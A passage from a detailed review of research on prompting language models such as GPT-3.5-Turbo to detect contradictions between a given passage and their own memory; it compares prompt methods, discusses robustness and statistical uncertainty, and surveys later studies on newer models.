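| Prompt | Recall, whole passages | Recall, single questions | Change* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step / answer-extract-compare | 0.728 | 0.426 | −0.302 |
| Break-down | 0.693 | 0.413 | −0.280 |
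| Chain of thought | 0.639 | 0.375 | −0.264 |
| Self-ask | 0.486 | 0.474 | −0.012 |
| GKP + self-consistency | 0.475 | 0.499 | +0.024 |

Self-ask rose to the top on single questions because its recall hardly changed, while the prompts that had ranked above it lost between a quarter and a third of a point. Those prompts all have the model go through a whole passage sentence by sentence or fact by fact. Self-ask and GKP have it write one short description of the subject and compare that with the passage.

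Going piece by piece helps on a whole passage because the model gets several chances to find something wrong. When the researchers swapped the subject of a description, they made most of its sentences false at once, and noticing any one of them is enough for a correct "yes". Suppose an altered passage has three false sentences and the model catches each with probability *d*, independently of the others. It then flags the passage with probability

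1 − (1 − *d*)³

Break-down's recall of 0.693 would require a *d* of only about one third. The same rule also increases false alarms, since one mistaken verdict on a true sentence flags the whole passage. A model that wrongly flagged 3.8% of true sentences would wrongly flag 11% of clean three-sentence passages, which was break-down's rate. The calculation assumes independent verdicts, but real verdicts are not independent, because a model that accepts the swapped subject in one sentence will probably accept it in the next. It still explains how break-down can gain recall and lose precision at the same time.

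A single question removes the extra chances, because only one detail matters and the model has to compare only one pair of answers. Break-down even stops at the first sentence that contains an answer. The result now depends on whether the model gets that one comparison right, and self-ask is built around it. Break-down's opening instruction may also cause errors, because it is still to check whether *any* sentence conflicts with the model's knowledge about the answer. The model could easily answer "yes" after finding an error in an irrelevant sentence.

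Part of the drop in recall probably comes from the labels, which are less reliable for single questions and so should lower every prompt's recall. But self-ask was scored against the same labels, and its recall barely changed.

Two studies from 2026 found a similar trade-off in other tasks. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) covers checking generated text against a source. On a set of news summaries, a single check of the whole text had a precision of 0.833 and a recall of 0.517. The paper attributes the low recall to dilution, in which one false claim gets lost among many true ones. Its own system checks claims separately and flags the text once it rates any claim false with high confidence. Its recall was often close to 1, but its precision was more modest. The system also splits the source into pieces of several sizes, so checking claims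 separately may not fully explain the higher recall.

*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared prompts on 11 newer models, in tasks such as judging patients' eligibility for clinical trials. Splitting the decision into parts raised recall to 84.7%, from 69.0% with few-shot prompting and 68.2% with chain of thought. Precision fell to 79.4%, from 85.3% with few-shot prompting. Neither study tests a model against its own memory, but both suggest that combining many small verdicts generally produces this trade-off, not only in GPT-3.5-Turbo.

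Wang and colleagues instead conclude from the success of break-down and the four-step prompt that the ability to detect conflicts depends on passage length. That may be true, but their test can't establish it, because all of their descriptions are about 50 words long and the prompts differ in much more than how much text the model considers at a time. Testing the claim would require using one prompt on passages of several lengths.

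They also don't fully explain why self-ask beat chain of thought on single questions, where its recall was 0.474 against 0.375. They say the intermediate answers narrow down where the conflict could be, but chain of thought also writes the passage's answer and then the model's own. Self-ask adds a separate question before each answer and an explicit question about whether the two answers contradict each other. Either addition, or just the different wording, could explain the higher recall.

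### Small changes in wording

A ranking of prompts is useful only if it survives a change of phrasing. Wang and colleagues tried four versions of the question with few-shot prompting and chain of thought, and report these F1 scores:

| What the question asks about the passage | Chain of thought, whole passages | Few-shot, whole passages | Chain of thought, single questions | Few-shot, single questions |
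|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it conflicts with the model's knowledge (original question) | 0.805 | 0.529 | 0.546 | 0.541 |
| Whether it contradicts that knowledge | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.580 | 0.541 |
| Whether it is consistent with that knowledge | 0.784 | 0.734 | 0.671 | 0.143 |
| Whether anything in it is wrong, as far as the model knows | 0.810 | 0.616 | 0.628 | 0.442 |
| Standard deviation | 0.010 | 0.084 | 0.047 | 0.163 |

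They rightly conclude that chain of thought is more robust than few-shot prompting. They also conclude that performance is stable on the whole, but this is hard to accept for single questions, where changing a few words lowered few-shot prompting's score from 0.541 to 0.143.

On single questions, the best wording of the chain-of-thought prompt scored 0.125 higher than the original wording, which is more than the 0.102 by which self-ask beat chain of thought in the main results. Two of the four wordings scored above self-ask's 0.621.

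The first row uses the original question, so it should reproduce the main results, but its chain-of-thought score is 0.546 rather than 0.519. If the whole chain-of-thought column is about 0.027 too high for a fair comparison, the best wording would drop to 0.644, still ahead of self-ask, and the next best to 0.601, slightly behind it. Self-ask might also have improved with a better question, but the researchers did not test other wordings for it. Self-ask's first place on single questions may therefore reflect the particular phrasing as much as the method.

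The top of the whole-passage ranking is just as uncertain. In this check, chain of thought scored 0.805 with the original question, already above the four-step prompt's 0.802. Chain of thought's whole-passage lead over self-ask and GKP looks safer. It scored at least 0.779 in every version, while they scored about 0.65, and no change of wording moved its score by nearly as much as that gap.

The third question asks whether the information is *consistent* with what the model knows, so "no" now reports a conflict. With this wording, the F1 score for few-shot prompting rose by 0.205 on whole passages and fell by 0.398 on single questions. One possible reason is that the model partly tended to repeat the same word even though its meaning had reversed. On whole passages it had mostly answered "no", which would now flag a conflict. On single questions it had answered "yes" more than half the time,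 which would now miss conflicts. The published check has only F1 scores, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test by asking every question in both directions.

### Examples, subjects and types of error

Wang and colleagues used four solved examples in their main results. When they varied the number on part of the data, F1 generally stopped improving at two examples, but chain of thought on single questions kept improving until its gains levelled off at eight. The main table therefore probably understates how well chain of thought can do on single questions, which is another reason to be careful about self-ask's lead.

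Sampling more responses made almost no difference. Taking a majority vote over five chains of thought generated five times as much text, but raised F1 by only 0.004 on whole passages and lowered it by 0.002 on single questions. The detection results for GKP all use a majority vote over five responses, while those for self-ask and break-down use one response per verdict. GKP still did worse than self-ask on both tasks.

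The type of error mattered more. GPT-3.5-Turbo was better at detecting a conflict when the researchers had replaced the subject of the whole description than when they had changed one name, date or number. Since two thirds of the items have a replaced subject, the average scores are probably too high for documents that are correct apart from one wrong detail.

The ranking might also change on a test made up only of single wrong details. On whole passages, self-ask would score lower because its short description of the subject often leaves out the detail in question. Break-down would also score lower because it would have only one false sentence to catch instead of three. Wang and colleagues do not report scores for each combination of prompt and error type, so it is unclear which score would drop more.

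The model also detected conflicts best in history and health sciences, and had more trouble in fields such as art history and anthropology. The mix of error types does not account for this pattern. Nearly all the history items have a changed detail, the harder type, yet history scores were among the highest. Anthropology scores were low even though 338 of its 444 items have a replaced subject, which is the easier type. Of these four fields, only art history has scores that the mix could explain, since 426 of its 485 items have a changed detail.

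Wang and colleagues suggest that a model does better in fields where its training data contained more conflicting information. They did not test this, and a simpler explanation is that the model knows some subjects better than others. The breakdown by field covers only few-shot prompting and chain of thought, so it doesn't show whether self-ask would lead in every field.

### Two-step questions and value judgements

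Wang and colleagues repeated whole-passage detection with two other kinds of material, again using only the direct question, few-shot prompting and chain of thought.

One set has two-step questions about celebrities, such as what the capital is of the country where a singer was born. For 400 questions, the researchers replaced the model's answer to one of the steps with a wrong one, which gave 400 conflicts and 400 clean cases. The other set covers 350 controversial situations, such as giving blood or accusing a murderer. The researchers collected GPT-4-Turbo's view of each situation and had GPT-3.5-Turbo write the opposite, which gave 350 conflicts and 350 clean cases.

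| Test | Prompt | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | Direct question | 147 | 225 | 73 | 0.668 | 0.395 | 0.497 |
| Two-step questions | Few-shot | 164 | 234 | 174 | 0.485 | 0.412 | 0.446 |
| Two-step questions | Chain of thought | 373 | 2 | 96 | 0.795 | 0.995 | 0.884 |
| Value judgements | Direct question | 62* | 288 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
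| Value judgements | Few-shot | 173* | 177 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Value judgements | Chain of thought | 272* | 78 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The starred counts are calculations: 350 conflicts minus the number missed.

Chain of thought outperformed the same two prompts by a wide margin in both tests and on whole passages in the main experiment. This is the paper's best-supported result, because GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4-Turbo detected many more conflicts on three kinds of material when it wrote out its reasoning.

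Few-shot prompting was less consistent. It beat the direct question on value judgements but did worse on two-step questions, where it produced 174 false alarms and 164 correct flags. Always answering "yes" would have given an F1 of 0.67 on this balanced set, well above the scores of both few-shot prompting and the direct question.

The near-perfect precision of the main whole-passage test did not carry over to the two-step cases either. Chain of thought raised 96 false alarms on at most 400 clean two-step cases, a rate of at least 24%, compared with about 0.1% on the 50-word descriptions. In the main test, the clean passages were descriptions the model itself had written, so its answers could easily match them. A clean two-step case requires the model to work out two facts and connect them, which creates more chances for its answer to conflict with a correct text. Real documents don't closely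 resemble either set, so either false-alarm rate could mislead someone planning to use these prompts.

The counts also show that the prompts were not judged on quite the same cases. The two-step questions included 400 conflicts, but the counts add up to only 372 for the direct question, 398 for few-shot and 375 for chain of thought. The missing cases may be replies in the wrong format. Leaving out up to 28 conflicts could not erase chain of thought's large lead, but the same practice could matter in the main tables, where some prompts are only a few hundredths apart.

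### How much could be chance?

Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If they ran the main tests on all 9,083 items, a recall near 0.5 would have a 95% interval of about ±0.01. With 400 conflicts, the number in the two-step test, the interval would be about ±0.05. Self-ask's lead of 0.099 in recall over chain of thought on single questions would probably hold up with either sample size. The F1 differences between answer-extract-compare (0.535), chain of thought (0.519) and GKP (0.504) might not, especially given the doubtful labels on this task.

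The mismatch between the main results and the rewording check is more worrying than sampling error. With the same model, prompt and question, chain of thought scored an F1 of 0.779 on whole passages in one table and 0.805 in the other. Most of the prompts ran at temperature 0, which should make repeated runs nearly identical. Perhaps the check used only part of the data, or OpenAI had updated the model between the two runs. Since F1 differed by about 0.03 without any change to the prompt, smaller differences between prompts are weak evidence that one is better.

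A better analysis would compare the prompts item by item. Suppose prompt A is right and prompt B wrong on 60 items, and the reverse is true on 20. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only these 80 items, because items that both prompts get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. If the prompts were equally good, a split as uneven as 60 to 20 would be very unlikely. Such a test can detect small differences reliably because both prompts are tested on the same easy and hard items.

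### Would the ranking hold on newer models?

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have rerun this comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The original paper tested the full set of detection prompts only on GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used GPT-4 only for the separate task of giving both answers.

Repeating the test would not be difficult, because Wang and colleagues have released their data, prompts and a program that runs them. But the released passages are based on GPT-3.5-Turbo's own descriptions, which may contain factual errors. A newer model could correctly report a conflict with one of these errors in a "clean" passage, and the scoring would count it as a false alarm. A proper rerun would have the new model write its own descriptions and then alter those.

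The direct question might also do much better now. In 2023 it required the model to reply in one word. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, whatever the prompt, so asking them directly is closer to the old chain-of-thought condition. Better results from the direct question would narrow the largest gap in both tables. The effect on the order of self-ask, break-down and the others is less clear, since they all already make the model write something.

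Recent work uses these prompts or studies contradiction detection, but not both. Huo and colleagues used self-ask and generated-knowledge prompting to answer questions, not to flag conflicts. Luo and colleagues scored whether five newer models mention a conflict in their answers or reasoning, but did not compare these prompts.

The closest recent comparison is *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026). Lai and Huang wrote 3,629 sets of passages about dated news events and tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and o4-mini, with several instructions for handling a passage. One instruction, "Knowledge-Anchor", has the model answer from its own knowledge and then compare that answer with the passage, much like answer-extract-compare. They used the paired tests that the 2023 study lacked. However, they scored the model's final answer, so a model that noticed a conflict and then chose the false answer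 would count as a failure.

Their results are still a warning against carrying a ranking from one model to another. In one experiment, Lai and Huang compared a "Baseline" prompt, which lets the model use both its knowledge and the passage, with a "Verify" prompt, which has it check the passage's reliability and then answer from the passage or decline to answer. They gave the models false passages about events after their training data ended, and counted how often each model adopted the false answer:

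| Model | Baseline | Verify | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 76.9% | −12.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 60.9% | −10.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 89.0% | −4.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 91.2% | −0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 94.1% | 94.0% | −0.1 |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 94.2% | +13.7 |

Verify was the better prompt for three models and the worse one for o4-mini, and it made no significant difference for the other two. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* found a similar split on clinical-trial eligibility. Breaking the decision into parts helped 8 of 11 models, including a 15.1-point gain for GPT-5 Mini, but GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points and DeepSeek v3.2 lost 6.3. Self-ask's lead over break-down on single questions could also shrink or reverse on another model, but nobody has published a test of this.

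## Can a model still answer from memory when the passage is in front of it?

Most of the step-by-step prompts ask the model to write down what it knows and then compare that with the passage. If the model copies its answer from the passage instead, the two answers match and it reports no contradiction (section 2).

If this happens in a share *s* of conflicts, a prompt that reports a conflict only when the two answers differ can have a recall of at most 1 − *s*. Copying does no harm when the passage agrees with the model, because the answers should match anyway, and it may prevent a false alarm by correcting a memory error. Copying should therefore produce low recall and high precision. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed this pattern with self-ask on single questions, with a recall of 0.474 and a precision of 0.898. But a model biased towards answering "no" would show it too, so testing for copying requires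 looking at the memory answers themselves.

The surest way to prevent the model from copying the passage is to ask the question in a separate call without it. Answer-extract-compare avoids the separate call by leaving the passage in the prompt and telling the model to disregard it, but the passage can still influence the answer.

### A copied answer

Wang and colleagues show GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses to a passage about economics. The original passage describes Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. The altered version calls this state "trade balance", which is actually the difference between a country's exports and imports. The question asks what economists call such a state, and the model's closed-book answer is "Pareto efficiency", another name for Pareto optimality.

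With chain of thought, the model wrote that the answer was trade balance according to the passage and "also trade balance" according to its own knowledge, so it concluded that there was no conflict. Self-consistency did not help, because all five sampled responses contained the same mistake, as did the break-down response. With self-ask and answer-extract-compare, the model gave "Pareto efficiency" as its own answer, but with self-ask it then failed at the comparison.

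GPT-3.5-Turbo could still recall the fact. When another prompt asked for both answers without asking whether they conflicted, chain of thought produced "trade balance" and "Pareto efficiency" from the same passage and question. The examples in the two prompts may explain the difference. Half of the detection examples show no conflict, so they teach the model that the two answers often match. The two-answer task consists entirely of conflicts, and its printed example gives two different answers.

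The model also copied when it judged the whole passage. Four of its five sampled chains of thought presented the false definition of trade balance as the model's own knowledge. The fifth correctly mentioned exports and imports and answered "Yes", but the majority vote discarded it.

Wang and colleagues chose this case to show their own prompts succeeding where others failed. It shows how copying happens, but not how often.

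### How often does the reported answer match the closed-book answer?

The two-answer task, the third in the 2023 study, comes closer to measuring this. The model receives an altered passage, a question about the altered detail, and an instruction to answer "based on the given context and your own knowledge respectively". Wang and colleagues scored the passage answer against the name they had put into the passage, and the memory answer against the answer the model gave when it received only the question. They removed items where these two reference answers were the same.

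The table shows the share of cases in which each answer was right and the share in which both were. The "two-answer prompt" is the one Wang and colleagues designed for this task. They did not run it on GPT-4.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5: memory | GPT-3.5: passage | GPT-3.5: both | GPT-4: memory | GPT-4: passage | GPT-4: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.031 | 0.206 | 0.628 | 0.057 |
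| Few-shot | 0.372 | 0.765 | 0.285 | 0.638 | 0.923 | 0.604 |
| Chain of thought | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.473 | 0.691 | 0.877 | 0.625 |
| Self-ask | 0.611 | 0.735 | 0.464 | 0.684 | 0.880 | 0.619 |
| GKP | 0.643 | 0.814 | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.865 | 0.656 |
| Two-answer prompt | 0.658 | 0.815 | 0.569 | – | – | – |

The memory answer scores lower than the passage answer in every row except GPT-3.5's direct question, where the model usually gave only one answer. GPT-4 did better with every prompt that included examples, but even at its best memory score, 0.723, more than a quarter of the answers were unmatched. With the direct question, GPT-4's memory score was about half of GPT-3.5's, while its passage score was higher, at 0.628 compared with 0.350. When GPT-4 gave only one answer, it seems to have chosen the passage's more often than GPT-3.5 did.

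Besides copying from the passage, a mismatch can also mean that the model gave a third answer, used a synonym that the scoring missed, or broke the required format. The results for generated-knowledge prompting (GKP) give a hint of how much these other causes matter. Its first call contains only the question, so the passage cannot affect the knowledge the model writes there. But the memory answer in its second call matched the closed-book answer in only 64.3% of cases.

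This has two possible explanations. The model's answers may vary this much between calls anyway, in which case copying explains little more than the gap between GKP and the other prompts, which is 3 percentage points for self-ask and 7 for chain of thought. Or the model may have written the right knowledge in the first call but not used it in the second, which included the passage. Counting how many of the wrong memory answers are identical to the passage's answer would show which explanation is right, but Wang and colleagues do not report this.

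Stricter wording helps a little. Two of the tested instructions call for two separate responses, and one of them adds that each must rest "solely" on its own source. With that addition, the share of cases with both answers right rose from 0.483 to 0.540 for chain-of-thought prompting and from 0.420 to 0.455 for few-shot prompting.

### From two right answers to a detected conflict

A model that has written both answers correctly still has to notice that they differ. Setting the two-answer scores beside recall on single questions gives a rough idea of how much goes wrong at that point:

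| Prompt (GPT-3.5-Turbo) | Both answers right | Recall on single questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 0.473 | 0.375 |
| Self-ask | 0.464 | 0.474 |
| GKP | 0.551 | 0.499 |
| Two-answer prompt / answer-extract-compare | 0.569 | 0.426 |

With chain of thought, the score appears to drop about 10 points between writing the answers and reporting the conflict, and with the prompts by Wang and colleagues it appears to drop 14. With self-ask, it doesn't appear to drop. But these differences can't be read as error rates for the comparison step, because the two columns come from different tests.

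The last row combines two different prompts. In the two-answer prompt, the passage's answer comes first, while answer-extract-compare starts with the answer from memory. GKP used one response in the two-answer task and a majority vote over five in detection. As far as Wang and colleagues describe, they removed items whose closed-book answer equals the altered name only from the two-answer task. If these items stayed in the detection test, they count as conflicts there even though the passage and the model agree, which lowers recall.

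A model can also detect a conflict without getting both answers right. If its closed-book answer is "Pareto efficiency" and it writes "economic efficiency" with the passage in view, it fails the two-answer test. But "economic efficiency" still differs from "trade balance", so the comparison would correctly find a conflict. Self-ask's recall is slightly higher than its share of cases with both answers right, so this must have happened at least occasionally, unless the model was guessing. Guessing can distort recall considerably. Few-shot prompting got both answers right in only 28.5% of cases but had a recall of 0.860, because it flagged more than half of all cases.

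### Why hiding the passage did not fix GKP

GKP is the only prompt that collects the model's knowledge without the passage, so it should have done best on single questions if copying were the main problem. Its recall was slightly higher than self-ask's, but its precision was only 0.508.

The two-answer task cannot explain the false alarms, because it contains no cases without a contradiction. Two possible causes, mentioned earlier, are that a question may be ambiguous without its passage and that GKP allows only a one-word verdict, so the model can't write out the passage's answer. A third is that when the model can't see the passage, its memory answer may differ from the passage's answer even if the two don't conflict. For example, a model asked only what industry uses acetamide for might mention plasticisers. After reading a correct passage about dyes and pharmaceuticals, it would probably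 mention those instead. Both answers can be true, but only the second obviously agrees with the passage.

If this is right, copying hides real conflicts but also prevents false ones, and GKP has neither effect. Some of GKP's false alarms may come from the model answering inconsistently. When Wang and colleagues asked the model 600 questions again, about one in ten of the new answers was invalid or incorrect. If the model slipped as often on clean cases and each slip caused a false alarm, slips would account for about 75 of GKP's estimated 121 false alarms in 750 clean cases. This estimate is rough, because the repeat test used a much higher randomness setting and GKP took a majority vote.

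A developer who hides the passage therefore has to make the question clear without it. For example, "What do factories use the compound for?" should become "What do factories use acetamide for?" Another model call could rewrite the question, but it has to see the passage and must not put the passage's answer into the new question. This is difficult with the acetone passage, because a model that replaces "the compound" with "acetone" copies the passage's error into the question, and the closed-book call will answer about the wrong chemical.

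### Does "ignore the passage" work on newer models?

A model can follow the instruction well if it has seen how. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave models false passages, such as one that puts Paris in England, with an instruction either to ignore the passage or to use only the passage. A model got credit for an item only if it answered correctly under *both* instructions:

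pair accuracy = share of items where the "use" answer is the passage's **and** the "ignore" answer is the one from memory

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, reached about 88% pair accuracy with ten solved examples in the prompt and about 90% after extra training on 2,048 examples. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right, so the model's answers from memory must have been right at least that often. The solved examples showed the model how to separate the passage from its memory. In one pair, the passage calls Bamako the capital of Lima, and the right answer is "Lima" when the model is told to follow the passage and "Mali" when it is told to answer from memory. Pair accuracy fell when the questions needed an extra step of reasoning, and fell further on arithmetic.

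Minder and colleagues also looked inside the model. They compared its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, for the same passage and question under the two instructions. In the trained model they found a single direction in layer 16 that carried the choice between passage and memory. If **h** is the activation vector at that layer and **u** is a vector of length 1 in that direction, they replaced **h** with

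**h** − (**u**·**h**)**u** + *c***u**

This replaces the model's computed value along **u** with a chosen value *c*. With *c* = 6 the model tended to answer from the passage, and with *c* = −6 from memory, even though the prompt no longer contained an instruction. The same direction worked in the version of the model without the extra training, which reached a pair accuracy of 73%, well above its accuracy with a written instruction and no examples.

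So the memory answer is often still available inside the model when a written instruction fails to bring it out. Few developers can use the method directly, though, because it requires access to the model's internals, which companies do not usually offer for their commercial models.

More persuasive passages are harder to ignore. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, first established what each model believed by asking it, in several wordings, whether each of two competing answers was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. Then they showed the model a passage, told it to ignore everything it had been given and answer from "your own belief", and offered four answers to choose from. The table gives the percentage of replies that matched the model's earlier belief:

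| Model | Passage agrees | Implausible contradiction | Plausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2 | 71.8 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 62.5 | 48.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6 | 51.4 | 18.4 |
| OLMo2-13B | 57.5 | 50.4 | 31.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 55.7 | 31.2 | 11.9 |

GPT-5.2 had by far the largest drop, from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. Adding an explanation of why the passage's answer was right lowered the open-weight models' scores further. Mistral-7B, for example, fell from 18.4% to 6.4%.

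Sun and colleagues tested whether a firmer instruction would fix this. Mistral-7B's accuracy on plausible contradictions rose from 15.3% with a neutral instruction to 23.1% with wording such as "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". But OLMo2-7B's average over all tasks and passages fell from 44.5% to 30.8% with the firmer wording.

These drops probably overstate how often models copy the passage. The plausible contradictions come from questions with more than one acceptable answer. For example, one question asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. The model's own answer is fishing, while the passage says that many residents work in fields such as IT, medicine and engineering. A model could reasonably switch answers after reading that, or treat both as defensible. The effect on conflict detection is the same as if it had copied, because its original answer no longer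 appears in its reply.

On simple facts, the best recent models follow the instruction much better. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used 100 questions from PopQA, a collection of factual questions about subjects such as films and books. The prompt contained one false sentence, a warning that the document might contain errors, and an instruction to use "your own knowledge, not the document". The published rates are how often each model gave the document's answer anyway. The starred counts are calculated from a breakdown by subject popularity. They reproduce all five published rates if those rates exclude replies matching neither answer.

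| Model | Document's answer* | Model's trained answer* | Neither* | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 | 70.8% |

GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini copied from the passage only 5 or 6 times in 100. That would limit recall to about 95%, far better than anything GPT-3.5-Turbo achieved on single questions. With Llama or DeepSeek, copying alone would hide around half of the conflicts.

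The "neither" column may include refusals, new guesses, and correct answers with short names, since the scoring ignored words of fewer than six letters. A new guess still differs from the false document, so comparing the two would correctly show a conflict. But if Gemini's answers from memory vary this much when a document is *true*, the same comparison would raise many false alarms.

Models copied from the document more often when they had less to recall from memory. DeepSeek followed the document on 76% of the questions about the least popular subjects and 39% of those about the most popular. For Claude, the figures were 12% and zero. This is a problem for detecting contradictions, because people are most likely to look things up when the subject is obscure.

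GPT-5.2's fall to 33.7% and GPT-5.5's 5 copies in 100 do not show that OpenAI solved the problem between the two versions. Jeripity Venkata used a single bare sentence with a randomly chosen wrong name, and some of the names were absurd. For example, one sentence named an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. GPT-5.2 was also fairly good at ignoring implausible passages, so a test with crude errors will make a model look better at ignoring passages than a test with well-written articles would. The 2023 study also used random substitutions, so its two-answer scores may be too optimistic for the same reason.

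A passage may interfere even if it is unrelated to the question. Jeripity Venkata reports a finding by Cheng and colleagues (2024) that six models disregarded an answer they knew in over 60% of cases when some text, relevant or not, came before the question. That rate is far higher than the 5 in 100 at which GPT-5.5 and Claude copied, and it probably does not apply to recent models clearly told to use memory. The result is still a reason to test prompts on irrelevant passages, which search engines often return.

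### Getting the answer before showing the passage

A developer can also collect the model's answer from memory first and show the passage in a later turn of the same conversation. Lai and Huang's Knowledge-Anchor prompt asks for the answers in the same order, but the passage is already in the prompt. Jeripity Venkata tested the version with separate turns on 444 questions. The test asked each model a question without a document, then told it that a new source disagreed, showed it one false sentence, and asked the question again.

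GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 84.0% of the questions, Claude on 85.1%, Gemini on 96.0%, Llama on 72.5% and DeepSeek on 53.4%. The second question did not ask for an answer from memory, so switching reflects whether the model trusted the passage over its own answer. Still, the results suggest that it is safest to store the first answer in the developer's own software and pass it to the comparison step from there. If the model is asked again what it believes, the passage could change its answer.

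How the model is shown its earlier answer also matters. When Jeripity Venkata put the closed-book answer into a single message beginning "You said", GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% when its answer appeared in the conversation as its own reply. Generated-knowledge prompting also pastes the model's earlier statement into a new prompt, which may be another reason why a model can write down the right knowledge and then fail to use it, although no one has tested this on conflict detection.

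### A memory step that nobody scored

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* uses a five-step prompt much like self-ask. The model extracts the passage's answer, states its own, compares them, examines the claims that cause any conflict, and gives a final answer. As section 1 mentioned, the passage is in view throughout. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* tested the prompt on 2,250 questions with altered passages, mostly made by changing a name, date or claim, or by adding distracting evidence. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

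| Prompt | Accuracy, altered passages | Accuracy, original passages |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, no passage | 44.7% | – |
| Answer from the passage | 63.0% | 84.9% |
| Use both, and override the passage if it conflicts with established facts | 73.5% | – |
| Five steps | 78.1% | 67.2% |

The five steps helped with altered passages, but the score does not show that the model recalled its own answers. Without a passage, Gemini answered only 44.7% of the questions correctly, 33 points below its score with the five steps. At least some of that gap must have come from something other than recall, such as true information left in the altered passages, lenient scoring, or the extra reasoning. In the second step, the model may have worked out "its own" answer from the passage.

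The loss of almost 18 points on original passages is also consistent with a weak memory. If Gemini cannot answer a question alone, asking it for its own answer encourages it to guess, and in the later steps it may choose that guess over a correct passage. The paper does not report how often this happened.

Its tests of the separate steps also did not include a version without the memory step. Accuracy on altered passages fell to 66.0% without the comparison and to 65.1% without the examination of the conflicting claims. In another test, the researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that it would trust the passage completely and that there was no conflict. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, while the accuracy of three Claude models hardly changed. This suggests that the reasoning Claude writes in response to the prompt may have little to do with how it reaches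 its final answer.

To reduce computation, one variant had Gemini first rate, from 0 to 1, how likely the passage was to contradict the model's own answer. Only passages that scored above 0.7 went through all five steps. Just 30% of the altered passages did, although a manual check of 200 found that 92% of the alterations had worked. Accuracy was 68.5%, about one point higher than expected from choosing 30% of the passages at random. The rating may have missed obvious contradictions, or the answers Gemini was given as the model's own may already have agreed with the passages. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* proposes collecting the model's answer from memory in a separate call with no passage, which would help tell these two failures apart.

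## Where do finding the right sentence and comparing the answers go wrong?

A prompt that compares two answers can fail at three steps. The model can give the wrong answer from memory, usually by copying the passage's (section 4). It can take the wrong answer from the passage, or it can misjudge whether the two answers disagree. If the steps fail independently, a prompt's recall is the product of three success rates:

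recall = P(memory answer right) × P(passage answer right) × P(comparison right)

Modest error rates at each step can lower recall considerably. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time, recall is 0.73. A success rate of about 78% at each step would be enough to produce self-ask's recall of 0.474 on single questions. Real failures are not independent, and two mistakes can cancel out, but the formula shows why someone has to read the responses to tell which step caused a low score.

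### The trade-balance case, step by step

The responses that Wang and colleagues print for the economics passage from section 4 contain errors at different steps. The passage calls Pareto efficiency "trade balance", so the correct verdict is "Yes".

| Prompt | Answer from memory | Answer from the passage | Verdict | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Not written | Not written | No | Unknown |
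| Few-shot | Not written | Not written | **Yes** | None visible |
| Chain of thought, single response and all five samples | Trade balance | Trade balance | No | Memory |
| Break-down | Trade balance | Trade balance | No | Memory |
| GKP, all five samples | Not printed | Not written | No | Probably after memory |
| Self-ask | Pareto efficiency | Trade balance | No | Comparison |
| Answer-extract-compare | Pareto efficiency | Trade balance | **Yes** | None |

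Whenever the model wrote down the passage's answer, it did so correctly. That was easy here because the passage has only two sentences and the first nearly repeats the question.

In GKP's first call, the model probably wrote "Pareto efficiency", as it did in the closed-book test. If so, it answered "No" all five times even though the right knowledge was in its context.

Self-ask's failure is the clearest. The model wrote two different answers and then wrote that they did not "directly contradict each other", without giving a reason. The wording may have contributed, because two names contradict each other only as answers to the same question. In answer-extract-compare, the worked example repeats both answers in the sentence that gives the verdict, and the model did the same, whereas self-ask's worked example has only the word "Yes" at that point.

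In the whole-passage version of the case, the model does give a reason. With self-ask, it described the trade balance correctly, then decided that there was no contradiction because the passage and its own knowledge used the term for "different concepts". But "trade balance" has no second meaning in economics that fits the passage, so the model had explained the error away. Its reason would be sensible for a word like "mercury", which names both a metal and a planet. With the four-step prompt, the model wrote much the same description from memory and found a conflict in both sentences.

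One chosen example cannot show how common each error is, and this one is misleading about how well the prompts work overall. Answer-extract-compare succeeds here where self-ask fails, but self-ask had higher recall and precision over the whole test. Few-shot prompting also gets this case right, but it flagged more than half of all cases, so a correct "Yes" is weak evidence that it detects contradictions well. Measuring how often each error occurs would require taking a random sample of responses and assigning every mistake to a step.

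### Choosing the wrong sentence

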